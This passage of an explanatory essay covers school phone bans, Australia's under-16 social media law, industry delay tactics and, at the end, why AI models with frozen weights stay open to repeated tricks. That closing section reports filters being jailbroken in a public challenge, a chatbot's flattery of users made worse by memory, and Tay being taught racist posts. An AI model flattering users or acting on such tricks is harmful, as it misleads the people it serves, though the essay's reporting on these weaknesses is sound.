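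Another option is to let people state their choice without the seller having to ask. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that people should be able to refuse cookies with one click, that websites should then wait six months before asking again, and that browsers should eventually be able to send a person's choice to every site automatically. Phones could similarly have one setting for autoplay and endless feeds that every app has to obey.

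## School phone bans and minimum ages for social media

Lockable pouches in American schools cut phone use sharply but had almost no average effect on test scores. Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts since 10 December 2025. By March 2026 the share with an account had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but more than 80 percent still used at least one of the platforms. The case for such rules is that many young people would like to leave a platform if their friends left too.

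### What it is worth to leave together

A student who quits Instagram alone misses the invitations and jokes her friends share there, but if everyone quits, her friends will share them somewhere else. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this difference in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students.

Researchers first asked university students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked how students valued a deactivation that included all participating students at their university, themselves among them. The average user was willing to pay $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. The researchers could carry out some of the choices, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

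A TikTok user would need to be paid $59 to quit while everyone else stayed, but she would pay $28 to have everyone quit, including her. She is off TikTok in both cases, so the $87 difference is the cost of being left out. An economist who asked only about quitting alone would conclude that TikTok makes her $59 better off, even though she would rather it disappeared.

The researchers estimate that 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist. Students without accounts would pay more than users would to have other students leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

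Some students may have said they would pay because it sounded like the right answer, and four weeks is short. But the offer covered only one campus, so friends elsewhere would have stayed on the platform, which may have made leaving together look less attractive than it is. Most experiments on voluntary breaks from social media also took people off a platform while their friends remained, so they can't measure what a whole class would gain by leaving at once.

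Parents have tried to solve the problem by agreeing to delay smartphones together. Families who sign the American pledge "Wait Until 8th" promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, and the promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed. A school can quickly restrict phones for all its students at once.

### Phones in locked pouches

The company Yondr sells a fabric pouch with a magnetic lock. Pupils seal their phones in it when they arrive at school, carry it all day and open it on a magnetic base when they leave. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) used Yondr's records on 4,607 American public schools that had bought pouches, and compared changes in these schools with changes in similar schools that had not bought them.

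Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 percent. To check this, the researchers counted the location signals that apps send from phones, subtracted those sent at night and at weekends, and divided by the number of pupils. By the third year, phone activity during school hours had fallen by about 30 percent. Teachers' phones and idle phones also send signals, so pupils' own use probably fell by more.

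Test scores hardly changed over the first three years, and the researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.008 standard deviations. High school scores rose by about 0.024 standard deviations, mostly in maths, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Middle school scores fell by about half as much. Attendance, online bullying and pupils' own ratings of their attention did not improve either.

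In the first year after schools adopted phone pouches, suspensions rose by about 16 percent and pupils' well-being fell by 0.2 standard deviations. The rise in suspensions later faded, and by the second year the estimated effect on well-being was a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, more than adults gained from four weeks without Facebook.

The later gain is less certain than the early loss because it is measured only in schools that adopted pouches earlier. Recent adopters have not yet had a second year to measure, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

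### Why studies of school bans disagree

In the SMART Schools study, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 schools in England. Twenty of the schools banned recreational phone use, and ten allowed it at certain times or places. Alp Sungu and two co-authors (2025) ran a randomized trial with nearly 17,000 students at ten Indian colleges, where some groups had to hand in their phones before class.

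| Study | Phone use | Well-being | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English schools, compared at one time | About 40 minutes a day less at school, but no clear fall over the whole day | No difference | No difference |
| American pouches, before and after | Much lower in class | Fell in the first year, then rose | Almost no change on average |
| Indian colleges, randomized | Lower in class, unchanged overall | No significant change | Grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations |

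The English study mainly shows what happens when schools also restrict phones outside lessons. Pupils who spend 40 minutes less on their phones at school can make up the time at home, and a ban that doesn't reduce a pupil's total use probably won't do much for mood or sleep. The comparison could also miss a benefit if schools with more troubled pupils adopt stricter rules more often. Goodyear and colleagues found that pupils who spent more time on their phones had worse well-being, but unhappy pupils may also use their phones more.

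The Indian trial gives the best causal evidence of the three because the students who handed in their phones were chosen at random. Handing in phones raised grades enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Weaker and first-year students gained most. But these were college students, and course grades probably depend more than state tests do on whether a student listened in a particular class.

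What students do without their phones may matter as much. Observers who made surprise visits to the Indian classrooms saw less chatter and disruption where phones were gone, but in American schools discipline problems rose at first. Allcott and colleagues speculate that younger pupils, who have less self-control, may replace the phone with other distractions, and that teachers lose time enforcing the rule. This would help explain why middle schools did worse than high schools.

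Earlier research is just as mixed. According to work cited in the pouch study, bans raised scores in England, mainly among weaker pupils, and girls' grades in Norway, but had no effect on results in Sweden. In a large Florida district, suspensions and other incidents rose in the first year of a ban, and test scores improved in the second.

Students' views can change once a ban is in place. The Indian students who had to hand in their phones became more supportive of restrictions than those who kept theirs. In America, students tend to oppose pouches, while parents support them and expect larger benefits than the researchers found.

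### Australia removes the accounts

Unlike a school phone ban, Australia's social media law applies all day. It requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from holding accounts, and it does not punish children or parents. The regulator, eSafety, applies it to Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Games and plain messaging apps are exempt. Since March 2026, the definition of a restricted platform has depended more closely on addictive or otherwise harmful design features.

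Companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and over 310,000 more by early March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). The number of children affected may be lower, because one child may have had several accounts, including some she no longer used.

A better measure comes from a two-year study, run with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, that follows more than 4,000 children and their families. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the results after three months.

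| Measure | Before the law | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-16s with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Under-16s who used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth and use by about a twentieth. The law covers accounts, but children can still watch many YouTube videos without one. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* reports that the share with a YouTube account fell by nearly ten percentage points, while the share with a Facebook account fell only from 12.4 to 11.2 percent.

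An independent study by Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and found no significant effect on whether they used social media or for how long. A study of that size could easily miss a fall of four percentage points, so this result is compatible with eSafety's. Children may also hide forbidden accounts from a government survey, which would make the true fall smaller than eSafety's figures suggest.

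Three months is early to expect habits to change. Louise Holly, a digital health researcher at the University of Geneva, told Internazionale (*I divieti contro i social media funzionano?*, 2026) that it was unrealistic to expect an immediate turnaround. The evaluation continues with a survey of the same families in late 2027, two years after the baseline.

### How children kept their access

Most children who kept an account didn't have to get around an age check. In an eSafety survey of 898 parents early in 2026, about seven in ten of those whose child had used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok said their child still had the account. Of those, two thirds said the platform had not yet asked for proof of age.

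Luke Wolfenden, a researcher on the 408-adolescent study, gave a similar account in the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?* Only 66 percent of the adolescents had faced an age check, and the most common check was typing in their age. Others lied, opened fake accounts or used private browser windows.

eSafety also criticized how the checks worked. Some platforms encouraged children who had already declared an age under 16 to try an age check anyway, and some let them repeat the same check until they passed. Suppose a face scan mistakes a 15-year-old for a 16-year-old one time in five. A child who may try only once has a 20 percent chance of getting through, and one who may try five times has a 67 percent chance, if each scan is independent. (The error rate is invented.) Parents who wanted to report an underage account often struggled to find out how.

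Meta (2026) says that it removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of June, over 500,000 of them before the law took effect. It uses AI to look for clues to a user's age in posts, such as birthday parties or mentions of a school grade, and tries to stop removed users from registering again. In November it also began using a signal from Apple that gives apps the phone user's age range if a parent has agreed to share it.

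Meta complains that some platforms check ages less strictly than others, and it wants Apple and Google to check age once for all apps. The complaint is reasonable, since a platform that checks carefully loses young users to one that doesn't. The proposal would also move much of the work and the blame from Meta to the app stores.

### Bigger fines and a case in preparation

eSafety has been investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of 2026. To win in court it must show more than that children still have accounts. It has to prove that a company failed to take steps that were reasonable given their cost, their effectiveness and the technology available.

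Until September the regulator depended heavily on what companies chose to tell it. Its head, Julie Inman Grant, told a Senate committee that this was like "relying on the accused to write their own confession", according to Biometric Update's *Australia's eSafety boss seeks easier access to documents*. A law that received assent on 11 September lets her demand internal documents and summon current and former employees, and doubled the maximum fine.

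Reports put the new maximum fine at either A$99 million or A$109.2 million, probably because Australian law sets fines in units whose dollar value rises over time. Even the higher figure is about three and a half hours of Meta's revenue, far below the 6 percent of turnover that the EU's Digital Services Act allows.

In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected Federal Court action against all five platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. In early November the government was still preparing its case.

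By then, Reddit and a Sydney group, the Digital Freedom Project, had asked Australia's High Court to strike down the law, arguing that it limits the freedom of political communication that the court finds implied in the constitution. According to Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026), the government argued that the burden on speech is modest and that platform features put children at risk of addictive use, poor sleep, depression and other harms. Its lawyer suggested that Reddit could build a version for children without personalized recommendations. The court isn't expected to rule before early 2027, according to SGĐT's *Australia cân nhắc mạng xã hội riêng cho trẻ em*.

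### Other countries follow

Australia's weak early results have not stopped other countries from following its example. Internazionale lists France, Spain, India and Britain among those doing so, with mixed success. In France, a constitutional body found that age checks violated the right to free speech, according to Biometric Update. Every American state has introduced some measure on minors' access to social media or other platforms, and many have run into trouble in court.

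In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, with access from 13 if parents consent. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would regulate several kinds of addictive design on social networks. Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on the act before it becomes law.

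Some governments would rather change what children see on social media than remove them from it. New York's rules make platforms limit personalized feeds and night-time notifications for under-18s unless a parent agrees. In October the lower house of Australia's parliament passed a "digital duty of care" bill, which SBS says would make companies protect children from recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll and like counts. The bill also covers AI chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. Such rules help 16-year-olds, whom the minimum age no longer covers, and 15-year-olds who got past the age check, provided the platform knows or suspects they are children.

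### Privacy, displacement and lost connection

A platform can't identify 15-year-olds without also checking people who are 16 or 40, so a stricter rule for children means more checks on adults. Australia tries to limit this by barring platforms from demanding government identity documents. The other methods also have drawbacks. Face scans are least reliable near the age limit, where accuracy matters most, and Meta's method uses software to read what people post. Apple's signal reveals less, because the app receives an age range and no document, but it works only if a parent set up the phone with the right age. Privacy is therefore a stronger objection to some kinds of age check than to a minimum age itself.

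There is still little evidence on what children do instead of using social media. Biometric Update reports that daily use of online messaging rose by 11.8 percent and of video games by 2.6 percent in the first three months. Messaging a friend may be a good substitute for an endless feed, but a game with loot boxes may be no better than the feed. Children may also have kept using social media in secret. Among parents whose children used it, the share who didn't know rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent, according to SBS. Children who hide an account are less likely to ask for help when someone threatens them on it.

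The objection about lost connection matters more if the rule does little good. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that large overviews of the research have found only small links between social media use and adolescent mental health, and that many adolescents see the platforms as critical to their social lives. An Australian Catholic University review of 90 studies found that online spaces are part of how young people learn and make friends, according to The Educator's *Research challenges narrative behind under-16 social media ban*. Teenagers who are isolated where they live probably have the most to lose from the rule.

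In eSafety's evaluation, most families said the restrictions had not yet affected them. A small proportion of children found it harder to communicate or felt less connected to friends, while others reported better relationships and less pressure to be online.

A partly enforced rule may be hardest on the children who obey it. In Bursztyn's figures, a TikTok user is $59 worse off if she leaves alone and $28 better off if everyone leaves. If her loss shrinks steadily as others leave, she benefits only once about two thirds of them have left. In Australia, account holding fell by about a fifth, which would leave her about $42 worse off. This is only a rough guide for children because the dollar values come from American college students, and a 12-year-old may value the platform differently.

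The evaluation found one sign that the pressure has begun to ease. The share of children who felt they were missing out fell by seven percentage points, and parents became less likely to think that all their child's friends were on social media. A collective rule should produce this change, but a three-month average can't show whether the children who gave up their accounts also feel less left out.

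## Why the response comes late: industry resistance and the lag

The response lag is the time between a product's spread, or the first solid evidence of its harm, and a measure that reduces its use. In the United States, researchers had good evidence that cigarettes were harmful in 1950, the first measure that cut smoking came in 1967, and the smoking rate did not halve until 2004. Societies have responded sooner to newer products, but few recent measures have cut use by much. The delay is partly due to harms that appear slowly and science that is disputed, and companies work to prolong it.

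### Four dates for five products

The table uses the same rules for every product. Evidence counts as solid once a controlled study or a large survey links the product to harm, even if it can't prove that the product caused the harm. A measure counts if a visible fall in use followed it. An asterisk marks a date that another researcher could reasonably move by several years.

| Product | Wide sale | First solid evidence of harm | First measure that cut use | Use halved | Years from evidence to measure |
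|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, United States | 1880s* | 1950 | 1967* | 2004 | 17 |
| Trans fats, United States | 1911 | 1990 | 2006* | By 2009 | 16 |
| Betting-shop roulette machines, Britain | About 2002 | 2007* | 2019 | 2019 | 12 |
| Loot boxes, worldwide | About 2010* | 2018* | None confirmed | No | 8 so far |
| Social media, children in Australia | 2006* | 2020* | 2025* | No | 5 |

Machine-made cigarettes went on sale in the 1880s, but American adults smoked an average of only about 54 a year in 1900, compared with more than 4,000 in 1963. Counting from 1913, when R.J. Reynolds launched Camel, would shorten the wait for evidence by about thirty years. The response is dated here to 1967, when broadcasters had to carry anti-smoking messages, but someone who gives more credit to the Surgeon General's report would date it to 1964.

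Manufacturers make trans fats by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil, which produces a solid fat that keeps well. Procter & Gamble began selling one, Crisco, in 1911. Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan (1990) fed volunteers different fats and found that trans fats raised "bad" cholesterol and lowered "good" cholesterol. American food labels did not have to state the amount of trans fat until January 2006. Hubert Vesper and colleagues (2012) found that trans fat levels in the blood of white American adults were 58 percent lower in 2009 than in 2000. Some companies changed their recipes before the labeling rule took effect, so part of that fall came before 2006.

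The 2007 date for betting-shop machines comes from a national survey in which about 11 percent of past-year players were problem gamblers, compared with less than 1 percent of all adults. The survey couldn't show whether the machines caused the problems or attracted people who already had them. "Use" here means the machines' roulette income, which collapsed when the maximum stake fell to £2, although some players moved to other games.

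The loot box date comes from a 2018 survey of 7,422 gamers by David Zendle and Paul Cairns, in which people with worse gambling problems spent more on the boxes. Belgium had banned loot boxes several months earlier, which shows that a government can act before the evidence arrives. Its regulator was able to do so by applying an existing gambling law, but the ban had no clear effect on what game companies sold.

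The social media dates are the least certain. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. The first large experiment that paid people to leave it, published in 2020, found a small gain in well-being. It studied adults, and scientists still dispute how much social media harms children. Australia's minimum age for social media reduced the share of under-16s who used a platform by only about a twentieth in its first months.

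### Slow harms and late proof

Before 1950, the response to cigarettes was delayed mostly because nobody could yet see the harm they did. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. Cigarette sales per American adult peaked in 1963, but the lung cancer death rate among American men did not peak until around 1990. Trans fats were on sale for 79 years before the cholesterol experiment, partly because heart disease was already so common that the extra cases they caused did not stand out.

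In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which refineries and carmakers had built their plants and engines around.

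Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve it. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out to be wrong. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose one suspicious new product in ten will turn out to be seriously harmful. Acting early saves 100 units of harm if the product is one of the bad ones and costs 5 units if it is harmless. The expected saving is 10 and the expected cost is 4.5, so early action is worthwhile. If the rule is hard to undo and costs 20 units, the expected cost rises to 18, and waiting is better. (The numbers are invented.)

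A company has to prove that a medicine is reasonably safe before selling it, so much of the evidence exists before anyone buys it. Cigarettes, roulette machines and feeds faced no such requirement. Graham suggests that individuals could adopt a similar rule for themselves, since it may become reasonable "to suspect everything new". Applying such a rule to a whole country would also delay good products, and most new products are not harmful.

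### How companies lengthen the delay

Much of what researchers know about industry resistance comes from tobacco companies' own documents. A few thousand secret documents were leaked in 1994, and a 1998 legal settlement between the companies and 46 American states made millions more public (Smith and McDaniel 2016, *The Policy Dystopia Model*).

In *The Policy Dystopia Model*, Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016) analysed 65 papers on how the tobacco industry fought taxes and marketing rules. In their account, the industry's basic argument is a story about a dysfunctional future in which the proposed rule costs jobs, helps criminals and punishes ordinary people without improving health. Companies get as many other people as they can, such as economists, shopkeepers and smokers, to repeat this story. If they can't defeat the rule, they try to delay or weaken it, prevent later rules, overturn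 it once it is law, or get around it.

The model is limited because most of the papers behind it concern rich countries and some of the events date back decades. Ulucanlar and colleagues also began by rejecting the idea that corporate lobbying is honest cooperation with government, so their method sorts companies' arguments without testing which were true. But other industries have used the same tactics.

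The best-known industry tactic is to fund doubt about the evidence of harm. In 1954, after experiments with mice had added to the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published a "Frank Statement" in hundreds of newspapers, promising to pay for research into smoking and health. The research bodies they funded helped them claim for decades that the question was open. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz (2016) found a similar case in the sugar industry's archives. A trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation, paid Harvard scientists $6,500, about $50,000 in 2016 money, for a review of diet and heart disease. The review appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 and did not disclose the payment. According to *In defense of sugar*, it stressed the uncertainty of the evidence against sugar and overstated the certainty of the evidence against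 saturated fat.

The effect of that review is less clear. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk* notes that some historians think the sugar industry exploited a bias that nutrition scientists already had. Many of these scientists blamed fat before anyone paid them to. The industry could still benefit, because a lobby can delay action just by prolonging an existing disagreement.

Predictions of smuggling are harder to dismiss, since high taxes do attract smugglers. However, Ulucanlar and colleagues describe how R.J. Reynolds created both an anti-smuggling group in Canada and a subsidiary, Northern Brands International, that maintained the company's smuggling networks. The industry then used the smuggling to argue for reversing a tobacco tax increase.

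Before Britain limited bets on roulette machines to £2, the bookmakers' trade association warned that more than 4,000 shops could close and about 21,000 people could lose their jobs. Britain had about 8,300 betting shops in March 2019, just before the limit, and about 7,700 a year later. By 2023, after the pandemic and years of growth in online gambling, it had about 6,000. Some jobs were lost, but the forecast was too high even if the limit caused every closure.

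Blaming the individual moves attention from the product to the customer. In 2015 a body founded by large British bookmakers began running the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", with the word "fun" in larger letters than the rest. The slogan leaves it to gamblers to stop and doesn't mention the product. In an experiment with online roulette, Philip Newall and colleagues (2022) found no sign that the slogan made people bet less.

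Industries can delay or prevent stricter laws by offering to regulate themselves. In Uzbekistan in 1994, British American Tobacco persuaded the government to replace planned tobacco legislation with a voluntary advertising code. In Britain, bookmakers and the government agreed a code in 2003 that allowed four roulette machines per shop and a maximum stake of £100. The agreement ended a dispute over whether the machines were legal in betting shops, and the £100 limit stayed in place until 2019.

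A company can also change the product and present the new version as the solution. Filter cigarettes rose from less than 1 percent of American sales in 1950 to about half in 1960, as smokers looked for something safer. Lorillard's Kent, launched in 1952, had asbestos in its filter for several years. "Light" cigarettes followed, with tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke.

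The official test used a machine that took a 35 ml puff once a minute and left the filter's ventilation holes uncovered, so light cigarettes scored low on tar. To get their usual dose of nicotine, smokers took bigger puffs, smoked more cigarettes or covered the holes with their fingers and lips. The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that these design changes had brought no clear benefit to public health. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived smokers about light cigarettes. The United States banned the word "light" from packets in 2010, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. For more than thirty years, smokers who might otherwise have quit had a product that seemed to make quitting unnecessary.

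### Lawsuits, and laws that stop other laws

A company can gain from a lawsuit even if it expects to lose, because the threat of a long and expensive case discourages governments from acting. When Canada considered plain cigarette packets in the 1990s, two tobacco companies hired the former chief American negotiator of the North American Free Trade Agreement. She told a parliamentary committee that plain packets would be unlawful expropriation and lead to huge compensation claims. Canada did not introduce them until 2019. In an internal document that Ulucanlar and colleagues quote, British American Tobacco advised using trade-law arguments to lobby governments even where they were "not conclusive in themselves".

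Technology companies often sue through a trade association, NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google. In its cases in spring 2025, federal judges struck down Arkansas and Ohio laws that required parental consent for children's social media accounts. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while the case against it continued.

Companies can also ask a higher level of government to forbid lower ones to act, which is called preemption. In California, four cities, beginning with Berkeley in 2014, had taxed sugary drinks, and others were considering it. The beverage industry then proposed a state ballot measure that would have required two-thirds of voters to approve almost any new local tax, including those for libraries and fire stations. According to Fortune, its sponsors withdrew it in 2018 in exchange for a state law banning new local taxes on sugary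 drinks until 2031. The governor, who called the ballot measure "an abomination," signed the law to get the measure withdrawn.

The state constitution gives cities with their own charters wide power over local taxes, so those cities could perhaps have ignored the ban on local drinks taxes. The law therefore threatened to take away all their sales tax revenue if they did. *Cultiva La Salud v. State of California* (2023), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes two cities where the threat worked. In Stockton, where sales and use taxes supplied about 35 percent of the general fund, a charity gave up on a drinks tax after collecting over 6,000 signatures for it. Santa Cruz, which relied on sales and use taxes for 20 percent of its general fund, removed its proposed drinks tax from the 2018 ballot and decided against trying again in 2021, although the council thought the penalty was probably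 unconstitutional.

The penalty applied only if a court found that the city's tax was a valid use of its constitutional powers, so it punished cities for acting lawfully. Industry groups argued that the judges should wait to rule until a city had passed a tax. The court struck the penalty down, reasoning that no city would dare to pass a tax while the penalty stood, so nobody could ever challenge it.

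Santa Cruz voters approved a tax of two cents an ounce on sugary drinks in November 2024, six years after the first attempt. *Sugary drinks tax gets a win, unequal access to California's beaches* (Malsbury and Brown, 2026) reports that the American Beverage Association and other business groups sued in May 2025 and lost in mid-2026. The association replied that a 2018 law passed with large majorities and has held down the cost of groceries, and that it "will not relent" in defending that law (quoted in Nestle, 2026, *Happy July 4*).

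Meta has sought broader protection from lawsuits in the US Congress. Reuters' *Meta lobbies Congress for protection from child-harm lawsuits* (2026) describes proposed wording that would make online companies immune from state-law claims over the safety or privacy of under-18s, alongside wording that would override state laws on the subject. The proposal was meant for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms such as compulsive use. Investor.bg's *Meta лобира пред Конгреса в САЩ за имунитет срещу искове* cites a source saying that Meta offered to drop its opposition to the bill in return.

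Meta said the text would set one national standard without ending existing lawsuits or granting blanket immunity. A spokeswoman for an association of trial lawyers, who earn their living from such suits, said it would end every pending case. The office of Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's two sponsors, said it had never seen the text and would never consider it. The bill itself passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024, then stalled in the House. Zougla.gr's *Axios* reports that the House has since approved a version without the duty to reduce harm.

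Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Zougla.gr, or a little over an hour's revenue. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (Issue One, 2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter. These totals include lobbying on other subjects, such as AI, and don't measure what the money changed.

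Meta also reaches parents through people they trust. The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Meta's Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws* (2026) describes an "Instagram Safety Camp" in Sydney in July 2025, five months before Australia's minimum age took effect. Meta's head of child safety told parenting influencers that blanket bans don't work and that parental controls do more, and the influencers passed this on to their followers. A 1989 Philip Morris document recommended much the same approach, saying the company would sometimes need to speak as independent scientists and sometimes as "the smoker". Meta says it discloses all its paid partnerships, whereas the tobacco industry often hid its links to the groups it funded.

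### When companies have a point

Some alarms about products have been wrong. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after rats that ate large amounts developed bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the cancer arose through a process that doesn't apply to people, and the label requirement ended in 2000. A manufacturer that had paid for research into that process would have been funding justified doubt.

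Well-meant health campaigns have also spread harm. In the 1980s, American campaigners pressed fast-food chains to stop frying in beef fat and tropical oils, and many chains switched to partially hydrogenated oil, which was high in trans fats. Tobacco companies' warnings about smuggling proved right in the Maldives.

Sellers sometimes understand a proposed rule better than the officials who wrote it. In Jamaica, industry protests led to a drinks tax that gives makers a better reason to change their recipes than the government's first plan did. A company can also have a legal right that a government has ignored. National Law Review's *Industry Plaintiffs Secure Preliminary Injunction, Pausing Enforcement of Texas’ Novel Ingredient-Warning Law* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked a Texas law requiring warnings on foods with any of 44 additives, because forcing companies to print the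 warnings probably violated their freedom of speech.

Industry doesn't always have the most money either. After Denver banned flavoured tobacco and vapes, local vape shop owners spent more than $240,000 to put the ban to a vote. Colorado Politics' *Court snuffs out challenge to Denver's flavored tobacco ban* (2026) reports that Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, gave over $5 million to the campaign to keep the ban. More than 70 percent of voters chose to keep it, and a judge dismissed the shops' lawsuit in June 2026.

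When a seller has an interest in an argument, governments have reason to check it, and they often can because most such arguments are predictions. They could ask a company to state in advance how many jobs a rule would eliminate, then publish the outcome later. *Looking back and planning ahead* applies the policy dystopia model to the reasons given for repealing New Zealand's smoking law, but their resemblance to industry arguments can't by itself show that tobacco companies supplied them or that they were false. *Industry strategies in the parliamentary process of adopting a sugar-sweetened beverage tax* applies the model to companies' formal submissions to public hearings in South Africa, which contain only what the companies were willing to say openly.

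### Is the lag shrinking?

The gap between evidence and action in the table falls from 17 years for cigarettes to 5 for social media. This doesn't necessarily show progress, because a product that spread after 2006 can't yet have a lag of fifty years. The fairest comparison is the time from evidence to halving, which was 54 years for cigarettes, 19 for trans fats and 12 for betting-shop roulette. Loot boxes and social media have not reached that point 8 and 6 years after the evidence, and they could still take less time than the older products or much more. The table also leaves out harmful products that nobody has acted against.

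The kind of product matters as much as the date. Food companies could replace trans fats with other oils and sell the same biscuits, so they had little to lose once customers could read the label. British bookmakers needed licences, so they had to obey the rules from the first day. A social media company that made its feed easy to leave would lose part of what it sells, so it has more reason to resist.

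Legal action seems to be arriving sooner. The tobacco settlement with 46 states came 48 years after the 1950 studies. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay 47 states up to $17 billion, about a month of its revenue. The agreement followed press reports in 2021 about Meta's internal research and lawsuits by 29 states in 2023. Tobacco companies kept their research secret for much longer.

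Meta, which denies the states' allegations, also agreed to change its apps. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. This clause addresses a real problem, since a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok, but it also lets Meta's rivals keep Meta's limit at two hours by refusing to join.

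Graham argues that products now change faster than customs can. The dates support him on how fast products change. Between 1950 and 1967 the main change to the cigarette was the filter. The Facebook experiment published in 2020 took place in 2018, and by the end of 2020 both Instagram and YouTube had added endless feeds of short videos, so the first good evidence on social media was about a product that had already changed. An app that ran one test a week between 2020 and 2025 would have run about 260 before Australia's rule took effect. The lag has probably grown if it is measured in versions of the product.

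The evidence is weaker for Graham's view that laws can follow only after customs have changed. Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts when about 86 percent of them used social media, and Belgium banned loot boxes when they were a normal part of popular games. But neither law has yet changed much of what children or game companies do, so Graham could reply that a law without a custom behind it is easy to pass but hard to enforce. Norway's smoking law suggests that a law can create the custom if officials enforce it long enough for people to get used to it.

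## Do AI models with frozen weights lack this kind of adaptation?

A person who falls for a trick can remember it next time, but most AI models can't, because developers release them with frozen weights, meaning the learned numbers inside them don't change during use. A trick that works in one session can therefore work again in the next. In the clearest test, which used programs that play the board game Go, a crude strategy beat a superhuman program in 97 percent of games, and three kinds of defence failed against new attackers. But a developer can correct every copy of a model together, as OpenAI did in about four days in 2025.

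### What still changes after release

A model computes each response from its weights and its current input. The developer sets the weights during training and runs identical copies for all customers, and nothing a customer types changes the weights. People stop noticing a banner advert after enough repetitions, but a model with frozen weights processes the advert the same way the thousandth time as the first. Repetition can't strengthen its response either, so it can't develop anything like tolerance or a craving.

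Other parts of the system do change. The speeds in the table are approximate.

| What changes | How it can stop a trick | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current input (in-context learning) | A user points out the trick, and the model's later answers take the warning into account | Seconds | The effect ends with the conversation |
| Stored memory | Software saves notes and adds them to later conversations | Seconds | It usually helps one user, and the notes can be wrong |
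| Standing instructions | The developer adds a warning to the text that precedes every conversation | Hours | Models don't follow instructions reliably |
| Filters | A separate program blocks suspicious inputs or outputs | Hours to weeks | They miss new forms of a trick and block some harmless requests |
| The weights | The developer retrains the model or returns to an earlier version | About a day to go back, weeks or months to retrain | Training may not cover variants of the trick |

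In-context learning can also work against the user. If a shopping assistant reads product pages before recommending a kettle, its input includes the user's warning about fake discounts, but also everything the sellers wrote on those pages. Stored memory has the same weakness and lasts longer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory sometimes made the company's chatbot's flattery of a user worse.

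In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested filters trained on a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The filters cut the share of successful attacks on one of its models from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past them in a series of eight challenges. Hundreds of people took part, and within a week four of them had completed all eight.

### Learning after release

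In continual learning, a model keeps updating its weights after release without losing what it already knew. Such a model could learn from being fooled, but the people fooling it could also teach it harmful behavior. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

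Developers also freeze weights so that they can test a model before release and know that customers will use the same version. Another reason is that new training can damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Some narrow products do update quickly. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, reported in 2025 that it was retraining, several times a day, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accepted. This closely resembles the optimizer's loop described at the start, so the fast learning serves whatever the company measures as success.

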